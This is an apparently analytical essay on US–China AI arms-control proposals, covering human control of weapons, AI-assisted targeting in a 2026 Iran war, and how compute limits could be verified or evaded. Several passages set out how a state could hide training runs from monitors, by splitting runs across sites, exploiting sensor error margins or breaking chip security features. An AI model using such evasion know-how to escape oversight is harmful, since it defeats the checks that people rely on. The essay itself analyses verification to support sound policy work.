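Suppose one of the two bakers buys a program to help order flour. The baker might read the program's sales forecast and decide how much to buy. The program might instead propose an order, which the baker approves with a click. Or it might send the order by itself unless the baker cancels within ten minutes. The baker is involved in all three cases, but a baker who is busy with the ovens will catch many more mistakes in the first case than in the last.

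Military writers usually say that a human is "in the loop" if a weapon cannot attack without a person's approval, and "on the loop" if it can attack by itself but a person can stop it. The first term covers both an officer who chose the target and one who accepted a machine's choice, though in the second case the officer's approval can add almost nothing. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence system misidentified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. Its crew had very little time to check, accepted the computer's classification and fired, killing both airmen.

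A person with the time and confidence to doubt a machine can catch its mistakes. In September 1983, Soviet satellites wrongly indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve many more, so he reported the warning as a false alarm. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, but if he had reported an attack, his superiors would have had only minutes to act.

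The Lima wording rules out a machine that launches nuclear weapons on its own judgement. It leaves both countries free to use AI to interpret warning data, recommend targets or guide missiles. A leader could therefore keep full control of the decision while relying on a machine for every fact behind it. It is less clear whether the wording allows a leader to decide in advance that a computer should retaliate if all contact with the capital is lost, because a human would have made that decision, but perhaps years before the launch.

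The Shenzhen wording is much looser, because a person who can only interrupt an attack still counts as involved. Under Bessent's narrowest version, a general could order an attack and then let thousands of drones choose their own targets. Earlier national policies would not clearly forbid this either. At United Nations talks in 2018, Chinese diplomats supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but their definition covered a weapon only if, among other things, nobody could stop it once it had started. A Pentagon directive of January 2023 called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but did not require a person to approve each shot.

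### Human involvement in the war with Iran

In the American and Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, the American military used Maven, a system built by the software company Palantir that uses AI to help find and select targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. American officials said humans made the decisions.

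A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but many people can review targets at the same time. If each target took one officer 20 minutes to check, the day's work would take about 333 hours, which 28 officers could cover in 12-hour shifts. Planners had probably also picked many of the targets before the war began, so the pace alone does not show that the officers were approving whatever the system proposed. To judge that, we would need to know how long they spent on each target, what they could see besides the system's own summary, and how often they rejected a target.

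One strike hit a school in the town of Minab and killed about 120 children. According to Newsweek, press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. These are different failures, though all could have contributed. Someone may not have updated a record, someone may have dismissed an objection, or officers may have trusted a recommendation they should have checked. Palantir maintains there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

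Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike. Both statements can be true, so an outsider who is told that a human decided learns little about what the machine contributed.

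If humans did approve the targets, the whole campaign, including the strike on the school, complied with every version of the Shenzhen understanding. China could carry out a similar campaign and truthfully say that it had kept its word. During the same war, a flawed intelligence report nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. A senior analyst prevented the boarding because they had time to reread the report and enough authority to be heard. A promise that guaranteed reviewers time, access to the original evidence and the power to refuse would be worth much more than a promise that a human will be involved. It would also slow attacks, so neither military is likely to offer it.

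### What an outsider could check

A rule requiring human approval exists in software settings and in the orders that crews follow. Operators can set a Patriot battery to wait for their approval or to fire automatically, and the launcher looks the same in either mode. If Chinese officers watched an American crew approve every shot in a demonstration, they would learn that the crew could work that way but not whether it would do so in a war, because a government that planned to drop the rule would be willing to give the same demonstration.

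Some other evidence would be harder to fake.

| Evidence | What it could show | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | Who is supposed to authorise an attack | Secret orders and exceptions |
| Exercises | Whether drones go on attacking after jamming cuts them off from their operators | Settings that a military saves for war |
| Command arrangements | Whether a unit has enough trained people to review its attacks | Whether those people review them carefully |
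| Test records | How often operators reject a machine's mistakes | Tests that officials leave out |

A rival that has to rely on its own satellites and radio receivers can probably learn the most from watching military exercises. If a swarm of drones loses its radio link and still finds and hits new targets, nobody can be approving those targets. Drones that stop or return when they lose contact are weaker evidence of compliance, since a software update could change this behavior before a war. A rival can therefore sometimes prove that a military has built weapons that need no human approval, but it can hardly ever rule them out.

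A military that intends to keep people in control of its drones has to train many operators and buy radio links that resist jamming. It could save much of this money by letting the drones decide. Heavy spending on operators and links is therefore a costly signal to a rival that people will stay in control, although a military might also want the operators and links for other reasons, such as reconnaissance.

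Test records could show whether officers check targets before approving them. Testers could hide 20 false targets among 200 real ones and count how many the officers reject. Officers who check properly should reject most of the false targets, while those who approve without checking will approve all 20. But the records would also reveal how well the system finds targets, which a rival would want to know even if it had no interest in verifying the promise.

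Storing nuclear warheads apart from missiles is a physical safeguard that outsiders can partly observe. China long stored most of its warheads this way, so people had to join the two before any launch, and a computer could not have started a nuclear war, whatever its software allowed. China has since built hundreds of new missile silos. If it keeps armed missiles in them, other countries will have to rely more on its word that humans control their launch.

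### Whether nuclear weapons are a special case

McGuire, the former Biden official who doubts that China would keep an AI agreement, treats nuclear use as the one case in which both sides give up nothing they want, because neither government wanted to let a machine launch its nuclear weapons. The American record supports him. The Pentagon's 2022 nuclear policy review had already promised to keep a human in the loop, and GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* notes that the Biden administration had explicitly prohibited such launches in a national security memo a month before the Lima meeting.

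Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, made only modest claims for the statement. In the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), he said he saw no imminent risk that anyone would hand control of nuclear weapons to AI, and called the principle a place to start. Asked whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry out the agreement, he answered, "No, obviously not."

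As with China's soybean purchases, keeping such an easy promise is little evidence that China would keep harder ones. Still, China acted as though agreeing to the Lima statement had some downside. GZERO Media describes months of reported Chinese resistance to nuclear arms talks of any kind, and a reporter told Sullivan that China had recently declined to sign a similar text in Seoul. Beijing may have objected less to the principle than to discussing its nuclear forces with a country that has several times as many warheads. It may also have withheld an easy promise until it could get something in return.

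A rough calculation helps to show why human control is easier to promise for nuclear weapons than for a warship's automatic defences. Suppose the defences detect something approaching, and an officer would take too long to save the ship from a real attack. Suppose also that losing the ship would do 100 units of harm and shooting down a harmless aircraft would do 20. Firing automatically is then better if the chance of a real attack is above 20/(100 + 20), or about 17%. The chance is tiny in peacetime, so the navy gains by waiting for the officer, but in a war it might be 90%, and waiting would be a serious mistake.

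Launching nuclear retaliation by mistake would start a nuclear war, so suppose the harm is 10,000 units. A country with submarines that would survive an attack loses little by waiting to be sure, so the harm from waiting might be 100. The machine would then have to be right 99% of the time before automatic firing made sense. But if the country feared that a first strike would destroy all its weapons, the harm from waiting might be 5,000, and the threshold would fall to 67%.

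McGuire's claim assumes both countries are confident they could retaliate after an attack. Soviet leaders were not always so confident. In the 1980s they built a system called Perimeter that could send launch orders to the missile force if an attack killed the leadership, though most accounts say officers in a bunker still had to act. China has a smaller arsenal than the United States and more reason to fear losing it. If AI made it easier to find submarines and mobile missiles, the promise that required no sacrifice in 2024 could become hard to keep.

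The calculation also suggests that shared fear of accidents could support more than the Lima statement. Werbach notes that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated against accidental nuclear escalation, the spread of nuclear weapons, and chemical and biological arms because both understood how terrible some outcomes would be. He argues that the United States and China have a similar interest in preventing advanced AI from acting in ways its creators did not intend. For instance, they could agree that in peacetime no armed drone will fire on the other's ships or aircraft without a person's approval. Waiting for approval does little harm in peacetime, and the rule would make both countries safer from a crisis that neither wanted.

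Werbach accepts that this reasoning has limits. Many dangerous uses of AI are also useful to armies and spies, such as finding unknown flaws in an enemy's software or persuading people to become informants, and he expects neither country to give them up. The same goes for autonomous weapons in wartime. A navy that requires human approval cannot use its drones if an enemy jams the links to them, so its incentive to break a promise of human control is strongest just when the other side is relying on that promise. Shared fear therefore restrains more conduct than McGuire's argument implies, but mainly in peacetime.

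### The Washington Naval Treaty

An agreement is not guaranteed to last even when it covers weapons that are easier to count. In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited their battleships. The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. Japan had wanted a ratio of 10:7 with the United States. Bargaining is usually difficult because each side keeps private how much it would concede, but American codebreakers had read the Japanese delegates' instructions. The American negotiators held firm because they knew the delegates could settle for 10:6.

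The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships, which took years to build in shipyards that foreigners could often see, so no country could secretly add a fleet of them. Countries could cheat on details more easily. Japan and Italy, for example, built cruisers above the permitted 10,000 tons. Even so, the battleship limits held for more than a decade. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave, and the treaty expired two years later.

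*AI Dialogue with China*, published by the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, and written shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, treats this as a warning. It argues that Japan gained an advantage by leaving because other navies had planned around the limits for years. Its second example is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union signed before secretly building one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. R Street blames both failures on the difficulty of verification and how little a country lost by defecting. It recommends talking to China about AI, including military uses, without accepting any binding limit.

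The explanation fits the biological weapons treaty much better than the naval one. Nobody inspected Soviet laboratories, and the other members did not see the cheating. But Japan withdrew from the naval treaty formally, as R Street itself says. That treaty ended because Japan's leaders, under pressure from officers who resented the lower ratio, no longer wanted it, and better inspections would not have changed their minds.

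R Street is more convincing when it says that a country could leave with little consequence, since the treaty set no penalty for a country that gave proper notice. But Japan's advantage was smaller than the essay implies. In the 1920s the treaty had held back the United States, which could have outbuilt Japan if Congress had been willing to pay. Once the limits were gone, American shipyards did outbuild Japan, although the largest programme began only in 1940. All five countries also saved a great deal of money while the treaty was in force.

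Human control of weapons is closer to the biological weapons case in one respect, because a government could break its promise unnoticed. R Street says that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, and compliance with a rule about who approves an attack is even harder to measure than a model's abilities. But the incentive to cheat is different, because the Soviet Union wanted biological weapons, whereas neither Washington nor Beijing seems to want a machine that can start a nuclear war. The comparison is therefore more worrying for the Shenzhen understanding, which affects weapons that both militaries want, than for the Lima statement.

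The naval treaty also required two years' notice before a country could leave, and the other governments could use that time to plan new ships. The Lima statement doesn't require notice, and no published account of Shenzhen mentions such a requirement. If one military stopped requiring human approval, the other might not find out until the two were fighting.

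## Limits on computing power and how to verify them

Compute is the part of AI development that governments could most easily count, and many proposals for limiting AI start with it. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips and as much electricity as a town, so it is much harder to hide than an officer's approval of an attack, which leaves almost no trace that a foreign government could see.

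The United States and China could limit the size of a single training run, the total stock of chips each country holds, or the building of new data centres. A limit on training runs comes closest to addressing what people worry about, the arrival of a much more capable model. But it is hard to check, because from outside a data centre looks much the same whether it is training one huge model or answering questions from millions of users. A limit on the stock of chips is easier to check, but it would also restrict hospitals and weather forecasters that use the same chips. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe the general dilemma of governments that want to curb a costly military competition without giving up the technology's civilian uses. A limit on new data centres would be the easiest to check because the buildings show up in satellite images, but owners could keep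 replacing old chips with faster ones in existing data centres.

Some laws already set thresholds for training runs, though developers may cross them if they accept extra duties. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risks. California's 2025 law on frontier developers covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as Biden's reporting order. In November 2025, the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the race to superintelligence, drafted a much stricter treaty. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s.

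### How many chips a large run needs

An H100 chip delivers roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during a long training run. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes 10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds of one chip's time. To finish in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, a developer needs about 32,000 chips. With 1,000 chips, the run would take nearly eight years, and the model would be badly out of date before it was finished.

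| Operations in the run | Chips needed to finish in 90 days | Time with 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 320 | 29 days |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 9.5 months |
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 7.9 years |
| 10²⁷ | 320,000 | 79 years |

At $30,000 each, 32,000 H100s cost nearly $1 billion. With their servers and cooling, they draw about 45 megawatts, so they could not run in an ordinary building. But 320 chips would fit in a large room, so MIRI's lower threshold would require much more intrusive monitoring. Even 16 chips could finish a run of 10²⁴ operations in about five years.

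Inspectors' work will get harder as developers need fewer chips for the same training run. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, put Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 chips at about 2.5 H100s each, so 13,000 of them could finish the larger run in 90 days. Better training methods also reduce the number of chips needed. If they halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, in three years a developer could match today's 10²⁶ model with an eighth of the operations, which 1,600 B200s could complete in the same 90 days.

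Chips are also becoming more plentiful. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*). The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, about 2.5 times a year since 2024 (You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). Even if total capacity grew only at the slower rate, it would be about 16 times larger in three years, and a cheat could get the same amount of computing power by diverting a sixteenth of the share needed today.

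Developers are also getting better at splitting one training run among several distant sites. A cheater could replace one site of 32,000 chips with 32 sites of 1,000, none of which would stand out in a satellite image. However, sending data between the sites slows the work down. The cheater also still has to obtain all 32,000 chips, so splitting a run is a better way to evade satellites than to evade a count of chips.

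Baker, Kulp and colleagues, most of whom work at RAND, an American research institute, wrote the most detailed study of how to check such limits, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They accept that no fixed ceiling is likely to hold forever, but think checking compute could give governments time to understand the newest AI abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. If governments needed more time, they could also limit chip manufacturing, but that would be costly.

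### What inspectors would have to establish

According to Baker and colleagues, a government checking on a rival's developers has to answer four questions. Did they do the work they declared? Did that work comply with the agreement? Was any known data centre secretly used for other work? Are there undeclared data centres? A rival that cheats will do so where inspectors are least able to detect it, so even excellent monitoring of known data centres achieves little if the rival can build a hidden one.

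The study proposes six "layers" of checks: security features inside chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle answer all four questions. The study treats satellite images as a supplement because a determined government could hide a building from them.

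| Means of checking | What it can detect | What it misses | Does it exist yet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales records | Large numbers of missing chips | Smuggled or secretly made chips, and what any chip is computing | Companies keep records, but there is no international register |
| Satellite images and power data | Large data centres and their approximate size | Small or disguised sites, and what the chips are computing | Yes |
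| Inspectors | Extra chips or altered equipment at known sites | Sites they don't know about | Only where a company invites them |
| Security features in chips | Which programs ran on which data | Chips that lack the features, or whose owners have broken them | Partly, but hackers can probably defeat them |
| Devices beside chips | Large undeclared jobs at known sites | Jobs smaller than the margin of error | Basic sensors do, but not a secure system that both sides trust |
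| Interviews and whistleblowers | Violations that many people know about | Violations by a small, loyal group | In other fields, but not between the US and China on AI |
| National intelligence | Secret sites, orders and purchases | Whatever the rival's counter-intelligence protects | Yes |

### Following the chips

Chips are easiest to count at the factory, because few companies can make them. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes nearly all of Nvidia's leading chips. The supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, also limits China's own production. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, Huawei's output in 2028 would be only about 11% of Nvidia's even if the company smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its domestic supply. Counting the memory that reaches Chinese factories would therefore give a rough upper limit on how many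 chips China was making in secret.

Inspectors could detect a large diversion of chips by checking a random sample, without tracking every chip after it leaves the factory. Suppose a country has registered 2 million chips and secretly diverted 32,000 of them. If inspectors pick 200 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips, they have a 96% chance of picking at least one that is missing. If only 3,200 chips are missing, the chance falls to 27%. The check also requires that every chip is on the register, that nobody can forge the serial numbers, and that owners have to hand over chips they say have broken.

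The Megaspeed case shows how far current chip tracking is from being able to verify a limit on computing power. The Singapore company bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia's chips, and CyberScoop cites reports of $12 billion in deals between the two companies. At $30,000 a chip, $4 billion would buy about 133,000 chips, four times the number needed for a 90-day training run of 10²⁶ operations. If a quarter of them reached China, a developer there could have carried out such a run. Investigators have not said publicly how many chips reached China, if any.

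The Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024, according to AFP's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). It asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The following month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list, and American agents visited the company's premises in Singapore. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, which the two departments confirmed only in November 2026. The Associated Press reported that Singapore had looked into servers that went to Malaysia and may have gone on elsewhere, contrary to the exporter's declaration. Malaysia was also investigating.

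So after two years, and with a friendly government's help, American officials had still not said publicly where the chips were. Under the payoffs in the table on slow detection, a delay that long would deter only the least tempting kind of cheating. Officials may know more than they have said, since prosecutors often keep evidence secret. But sellers have also missed buyers on Washington's own blacklist. Yang (2026), in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, cited records showing that Chinese universities on the list had obtained Nvidia chips.

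Megaspeed is a poor guide to how well a treaty would work, though. China never accepted the export controls, so Chinese officials have no reason to help enforce them, and American law did not require anyone to track each chip throughout its lifetime. An agreement could require China to account for its chips, and failing to do so would itself be a violation.

A count of chips in China would also miss the ones that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Russian trade site ServerNews, citing the *South China Morning Post*, put this rented capacity at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Renting was largely legal before the November chip rule, so it isn't evidence of cheating. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot know how China uses this compute unless cloud companies have to identify their customers.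 The new rule should help, because it makes data centres and chip sellers check who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. For a stock limit to work, the two governments would have to decide whether a chip in Malaysia counts towards the country that owns it, the country that rents it or Malaysia.

### What satellites showed at Horinger

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. Cottier and Bye, of Epoch AI, estimated its computing capacity from satellite images they bought. They looked for cooling equipment, since nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. They left out one zone of the campus because it had few cooling towers and probably held ordinary servers. From the type, size and number of cooling units on four other buildings, they estimated that the computers inside could draw 286 megawatts. Water vapour above one tower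 and blurred fan blades on others suggested that the site was running.

Cottier and Bye estimated the number of chips from the buildings' power by assuming that Huawei had filled them with the chips it was selling about four months earlier. This gave about 113,000 chips in the three buildings already operating, with the computing power of 81,000 H100s. Their 90% range was 36,000 to 141,000. By their estimate, the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, had about 14 times as much computing power.

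If Huawei could link all these chips and use them as efficiently as H100s, it could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 36 days. The run would take 80 days at the bottom of the range and about three weeks at the top. The estimate is therefore good enough to show that Horinger could break a limit of 10²⁶, but too rough to show whether Huawei had gone 20% over an agreed number of chips. It also doesn't show what the chips have been used for.

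Horinger was an easy case because Huawei was not hiding it and had published documents about its equipment. Outsiders disagree much more about China's total computing capacity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) mapped more than 1,000 Chinese data centres for SemiAnalysis, a company that sells such data, and noted that published estimates of the total differed by a factor of 15. Some of this disagreement arose because few foreigners had tried to count building by building. Intelligence agencies have better satellites than Epoch AI and can also intercept messages or recruit an engineer. But an agency that catches a rival cheating may be unable to prove it to anyone else without revealing its source.

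### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors inside a known data centre could count the chips, but they would learn little about a training run by looking at them. One solution is to have the chips record their own activity. Some chips already have security features that restrict which basic software they run and can sign a record of which program processed which data. The UK AI Security Institute has used such features in a pilot with Anthropic to test a model without exposing the company's secrets.

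However, a chip's owner has months alone with it and plenty of reason to break its security. Baker and colleagues report that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of this technology. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after the chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion. Chinese officials would also have to trust security features designed by an American company, or American officials would have to trust features designed by Huawei.

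Separate devices avoid some of these problems, because the two governments could design them together and attach them to existing chips. A network tap could copy a random sample of the data passing between chips, and analysts could check whether it matched the declared job. The best taps would require manufacturers to redesign equipment close to the chip, and even these taps can't read encrypted traffic without the key. Power sensors are simpler. If a developer says its chips spent March answering users' questions, the chips' electricity use should match that kind of work. Inspectors could also rerun random pieces of a declared training run on their own chips to see whether they got nearly the same result.

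Sensors have a margin of error, which can hide more computing at a bigger site. If they could account for 95% of a data centre's computing, the remaining 5% at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, would equal about 4,000 H100s, which would take two years to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations. At Colossus 2, in Tennessee, it would equal about 57,000, which would take less than two months. China would therefore need more precise sensors at Colossus 2 than the United States would need at Horinger.

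People who know about a secret training run could report it, and they are harder to control than machines. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 to Gemini. Suppose each person who knew about a secret run independently had a 1% chance of reporting it within a year. The chance of at least one report would be 94% if 287 people knew and 18% if 20 did. The real chances may be lower, because a government would choose people it trusted. Inspectors could also interview staff and compare their accounts, as nuclear inspectors do.

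This method would probably work better in the United States, where employees are freer to talk, than in China, but it may become weaker in both countries. Baker and colleagues point out that AI could reduce the number of people needed for a secret project, although somebody would still have to build and run the data centre.

### How inspections expose secrets

Suppose one of the two bakers promises to make no more than 500 loaves a day. The rival could count the flour sacks at the door, but might miss flour delivered at the back. An afternoon in the kitchen would show whether the baker was keeping the promise, but it would also reveal the recipe. The baker might therefore refuse the visit even while keeping to the limit.

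In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that countries seldom limit their weapons mainly because a country that reveals enough to prove that it is complying may also show its rival where to attack. Arms races are costly, so two rivals should prefer a deal to an arms race, just as they should prefer one to war. Fear of cheating doesn't fully explain why they don't reach a deal, because each could let the other inspect its weapons.

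In their model, country A watches country B, which has promised not to arm. If B cheats, its attempt costs k and has a chance λ of succeeding in each period. Success would leave B better off by G than having no deal. If the attempt does not succeed at once, A notices it with probability t. The deal is worth S more to the two countries together than having none, and A can use up to that much to reward B for complying. With d again as the discount factor, a deal can hold only if

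d[λ + t(1 − λ)]S ≥ dλG − k.

The left-hand side is the reward that B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right-hand side is what it can expect to gain. Suppose d is 0.9, λ is 0.1, G is 8, k is 0.1 and S is 2. For the deal to hold, A must then have at least a 27% chance of noticing cheating in each period. If both countries feared the race more, so that S rose to 4 while G stayed the same, 8% would be enough.

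If country A's satellites and spies give it a good enough chance of detecting violations of a limit on computing power, country B doesn't have to admit inspectors. Otherwise B has to allow inspections, and what A learns from them may give A an advantage in a conflict. If A learns too much, it may gain by breaking the deal and exploiting the information, so B does better to refuse. There may be no level of inspection that satisfies A without revealing more than B can accept.

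Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in three periods that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Iraq had little left to hide, but its obstruction convinced others otherwise. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits without them. The 1922 naval treaty avoided this problem because spies could verify the number of battleships. Most American and Soviet agreements during the Cold War similarly covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

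The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspections when these revealed little beyond what was being verified. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors stood outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what came out of the gate, but they had no right to wander around inside. Inspectors could monitor a chip factory in much the same way, counting the chips that left without learning how the factory made them.

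### What Anthropic let METR see and publish

The closest thing to an inspection of a frontier developer took place in 2026, when Anthropic opened some of its records to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Over 11 weeks, its team reviewed data on unreleased models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

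METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessment team had found most informative, saying the information could speed up other developers.

The trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe appeared here even though Anthropic had invited METR and METR was not a competitor. A Chinese inspector would presumably have seen far less, as would an American inspector in a Chinese laboratory. But METR did see the evidence, because the redactions applied only to what it published. It also had the right to say that redactions had been made and whether its conclusions depended on them. If both sides trust an inspector, it can therefore learn a secret and release only a verdict. Washington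 and Beijing would have to find or create an organisation they both trusted enough to do this.

The review also shows that some rules are hard to check even from inside. Lorica notes that the estimate of how much faster progress had become ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the tests. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on a private version of the company's report, the team agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Two governments could have the same disagreement about any limit on abilities or the pace of progress, though a limit of 10²⁶ operations leaves less room for it.

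But a compute limit might miss part of the danger. The METR researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and they tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI. That help also needs compute, but in many small jobs that a cap on single training runs would not cover. A limit on the total stock of chips would cover those jobs, though less precisely.

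Technology might ease the trade-off. Baker and colleagues suggest a small group of computers that the two sides guard together. The developer would load its model and records onto them. The inspectors would make sure that the computers actually ran the agreed test, and the developer would make sure that almost nothing came out except "pass" or "fail". Neither government has announced plans to build such a system, and both would worry about hidden flaws in the other's equipment.

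### Whether any deal is "impossible to verify"

McGuire writes that any agreement limiting China's AI development "would be impossible to verify". R Street similarly argues that no count of a model's parameters tracks its abilities, and that a compliant research programme looks the same as one that breaks the rules. Both are largely right about limits on what a model can do and limits on research.

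They are less convincing about hardware. McGuire's own case for tighter export controls relies on an estimate that China will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms this year. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, make a similar estimate for the two leading chip designers, with Huawei producing roughly 4% as much as Nvidia. If outsiders can estimate China's production well enough to base a policy on it, they can probably notice a very large violation of a limit on chips. McGuire also expects better American AI to help detect cheating, so he seems to think verification is impossible only for now.

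Verification doesn't have to be certain to catch cheating. In Gan's model of a pause, a 32% chance of discovering cheating in time was enough at the start. Suppose chip records, satellites and informants each had a one-in-four chance of exposing a secret run within six months. If their failures were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 58%. They would not be fully independent, because a government that could smuggle 32,000 chips past the customs records might also be good at silencing engineers. But evading one method can make cheating easier to detect by another. For example, a government that moves its chips underground to hide them from satellites has to hire builders, who could become informants.

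The reply works best for a limit on large new data centres or on the total stock of chips, set high enough that cheating would require tens of thousands of chips. Even then, China would have to let inspectors sample its chips, and the United States would have to let Chinese or neutral inspectors do the same in places like Tennessee. The reply works much less well for a cap on single training runs, since most devices that could check one haven't been built or are easy to defeat. It fails for a threshold as low as MIRI's unless both countries accept monitoring of quite small computer rooms.

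McGuire is therefore right that the two governments could not verify a strict limit on training today. Baker and colleagues list the missing pieces, including tamper-proof cases for servers, better ways to infer a chip's work from its power use, and teams of hackers to attack the designs before anyone relies on them. Engineers could start on all of these without a treaty. The two governments could also test sensors at one data centre each, using old chips and a made-up training run, so that neither had to show the other a real model.

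## Enforcement and the rival negotiating strategies

If inspectors discovered that the United States or China was secretly training a model above an agreed limit, no court could force that country to stop. Neither country accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, and each can veto United Nations Security Council resolutions. The injured government would have to impose the penalty itself, and the penalty would have to outweigh what the violator expected to gain.

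### Chips and rare earths as hostages

Medieval rulers sometimes left a son as a hostage at a rival's court to guarantee a treaty. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) applies the idea to business, where companies make their promises to each other believable with investments that they can't easily undo or use elsewhere. A hostage in this sense is anything valuable that one side places in the other's power and will lose if it breaks its word.

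Suppose one of the two bakers owns the only flour mill in town and the other makes the only yeast. If either opens on a Sunday, the other can stop deliveries on Monday. The United States and China are in a similar position, because American factories need Chinese rare earths and Chinese developers want American chips. Each could back its promises on AI by staying dependent on the other.

The faster a country can replace the other's supplies, the weaker the guarantee. Suppose a country would gain 30 units from breaking a compute limit and lose 10 for each quarter it went without those supplies. It does better to comply if replacing them takes six quarters, because it would lose 60, but does better to cheat if replacing them takes two, because it would lose only 20.

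China is trying to shorten that time. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200 chips each. One company's allowance would have been enough for two simultaneous 90-day training runs of 10²⁶ operations each. If Chinese developers had come to rely on these deliveries, the ability to stop them would have given Washington valuable leverage. But Nvidia had delivered none by late May, and in November Bessent said there were few orders. The Fudan researchers wrote that China was unlikely to build critical computing infrastructure on foreign supplies it considered unstable. They also mentioned fears that the Americans would tamper with the chips, which had to pass through the United States for testing.

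Chinese companies made more than 41% of the AI chips shipped in China in 2025, according to Fudan University. But Huawei still produces a small fraction of Nvidia's computing power, so American chips should remain valuable to Chinese developers for some years. The United States is also looking for other suppliers of rare earths. In July 2025, the Pentagon agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, which runs the only large American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price.

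The two hostages also work differently. Factories use up rare earths, so a cut-off disrupts production as soon as their stocks run out. Chips that China has already received keep working, so Washington can withhold only future deliveries.

Each government might threaten a cut-off and then decide against it, because cutting off chips hurts Nvidia and cutting off rare earths hurts Chinese exporters. The trade war makes this less of a worry, since both governments did restrict supplies that the other needed in 2025. But they began to ease those restrictions within weeks or months, and it is much less certain that either would keep up a cut-off for a year or more over a broken AI promise.

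As both countries find other suppliers, the hostages lose value, perhaps at different speeds. If the United States could replace Chinese rare earths by 2028 and China still needed American chips, China would lose its means of punishing the United States. If China expected this, it might restrict rare earth exports while the United States still needed them, for the same reason that a declining power may fight early.

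### Penalties that return by default

Leaders usually have to decide to punish cheating, and they may avoid doing so because retaliation would hurt their own companies. The Biden administration, for instance, imposed no new tariffs when China missed its Phase One purchase targets. Under the trade truce, by contrast, the suspended tariffs and controls return automatically on 10 January 2027 if the two governments do nothing.

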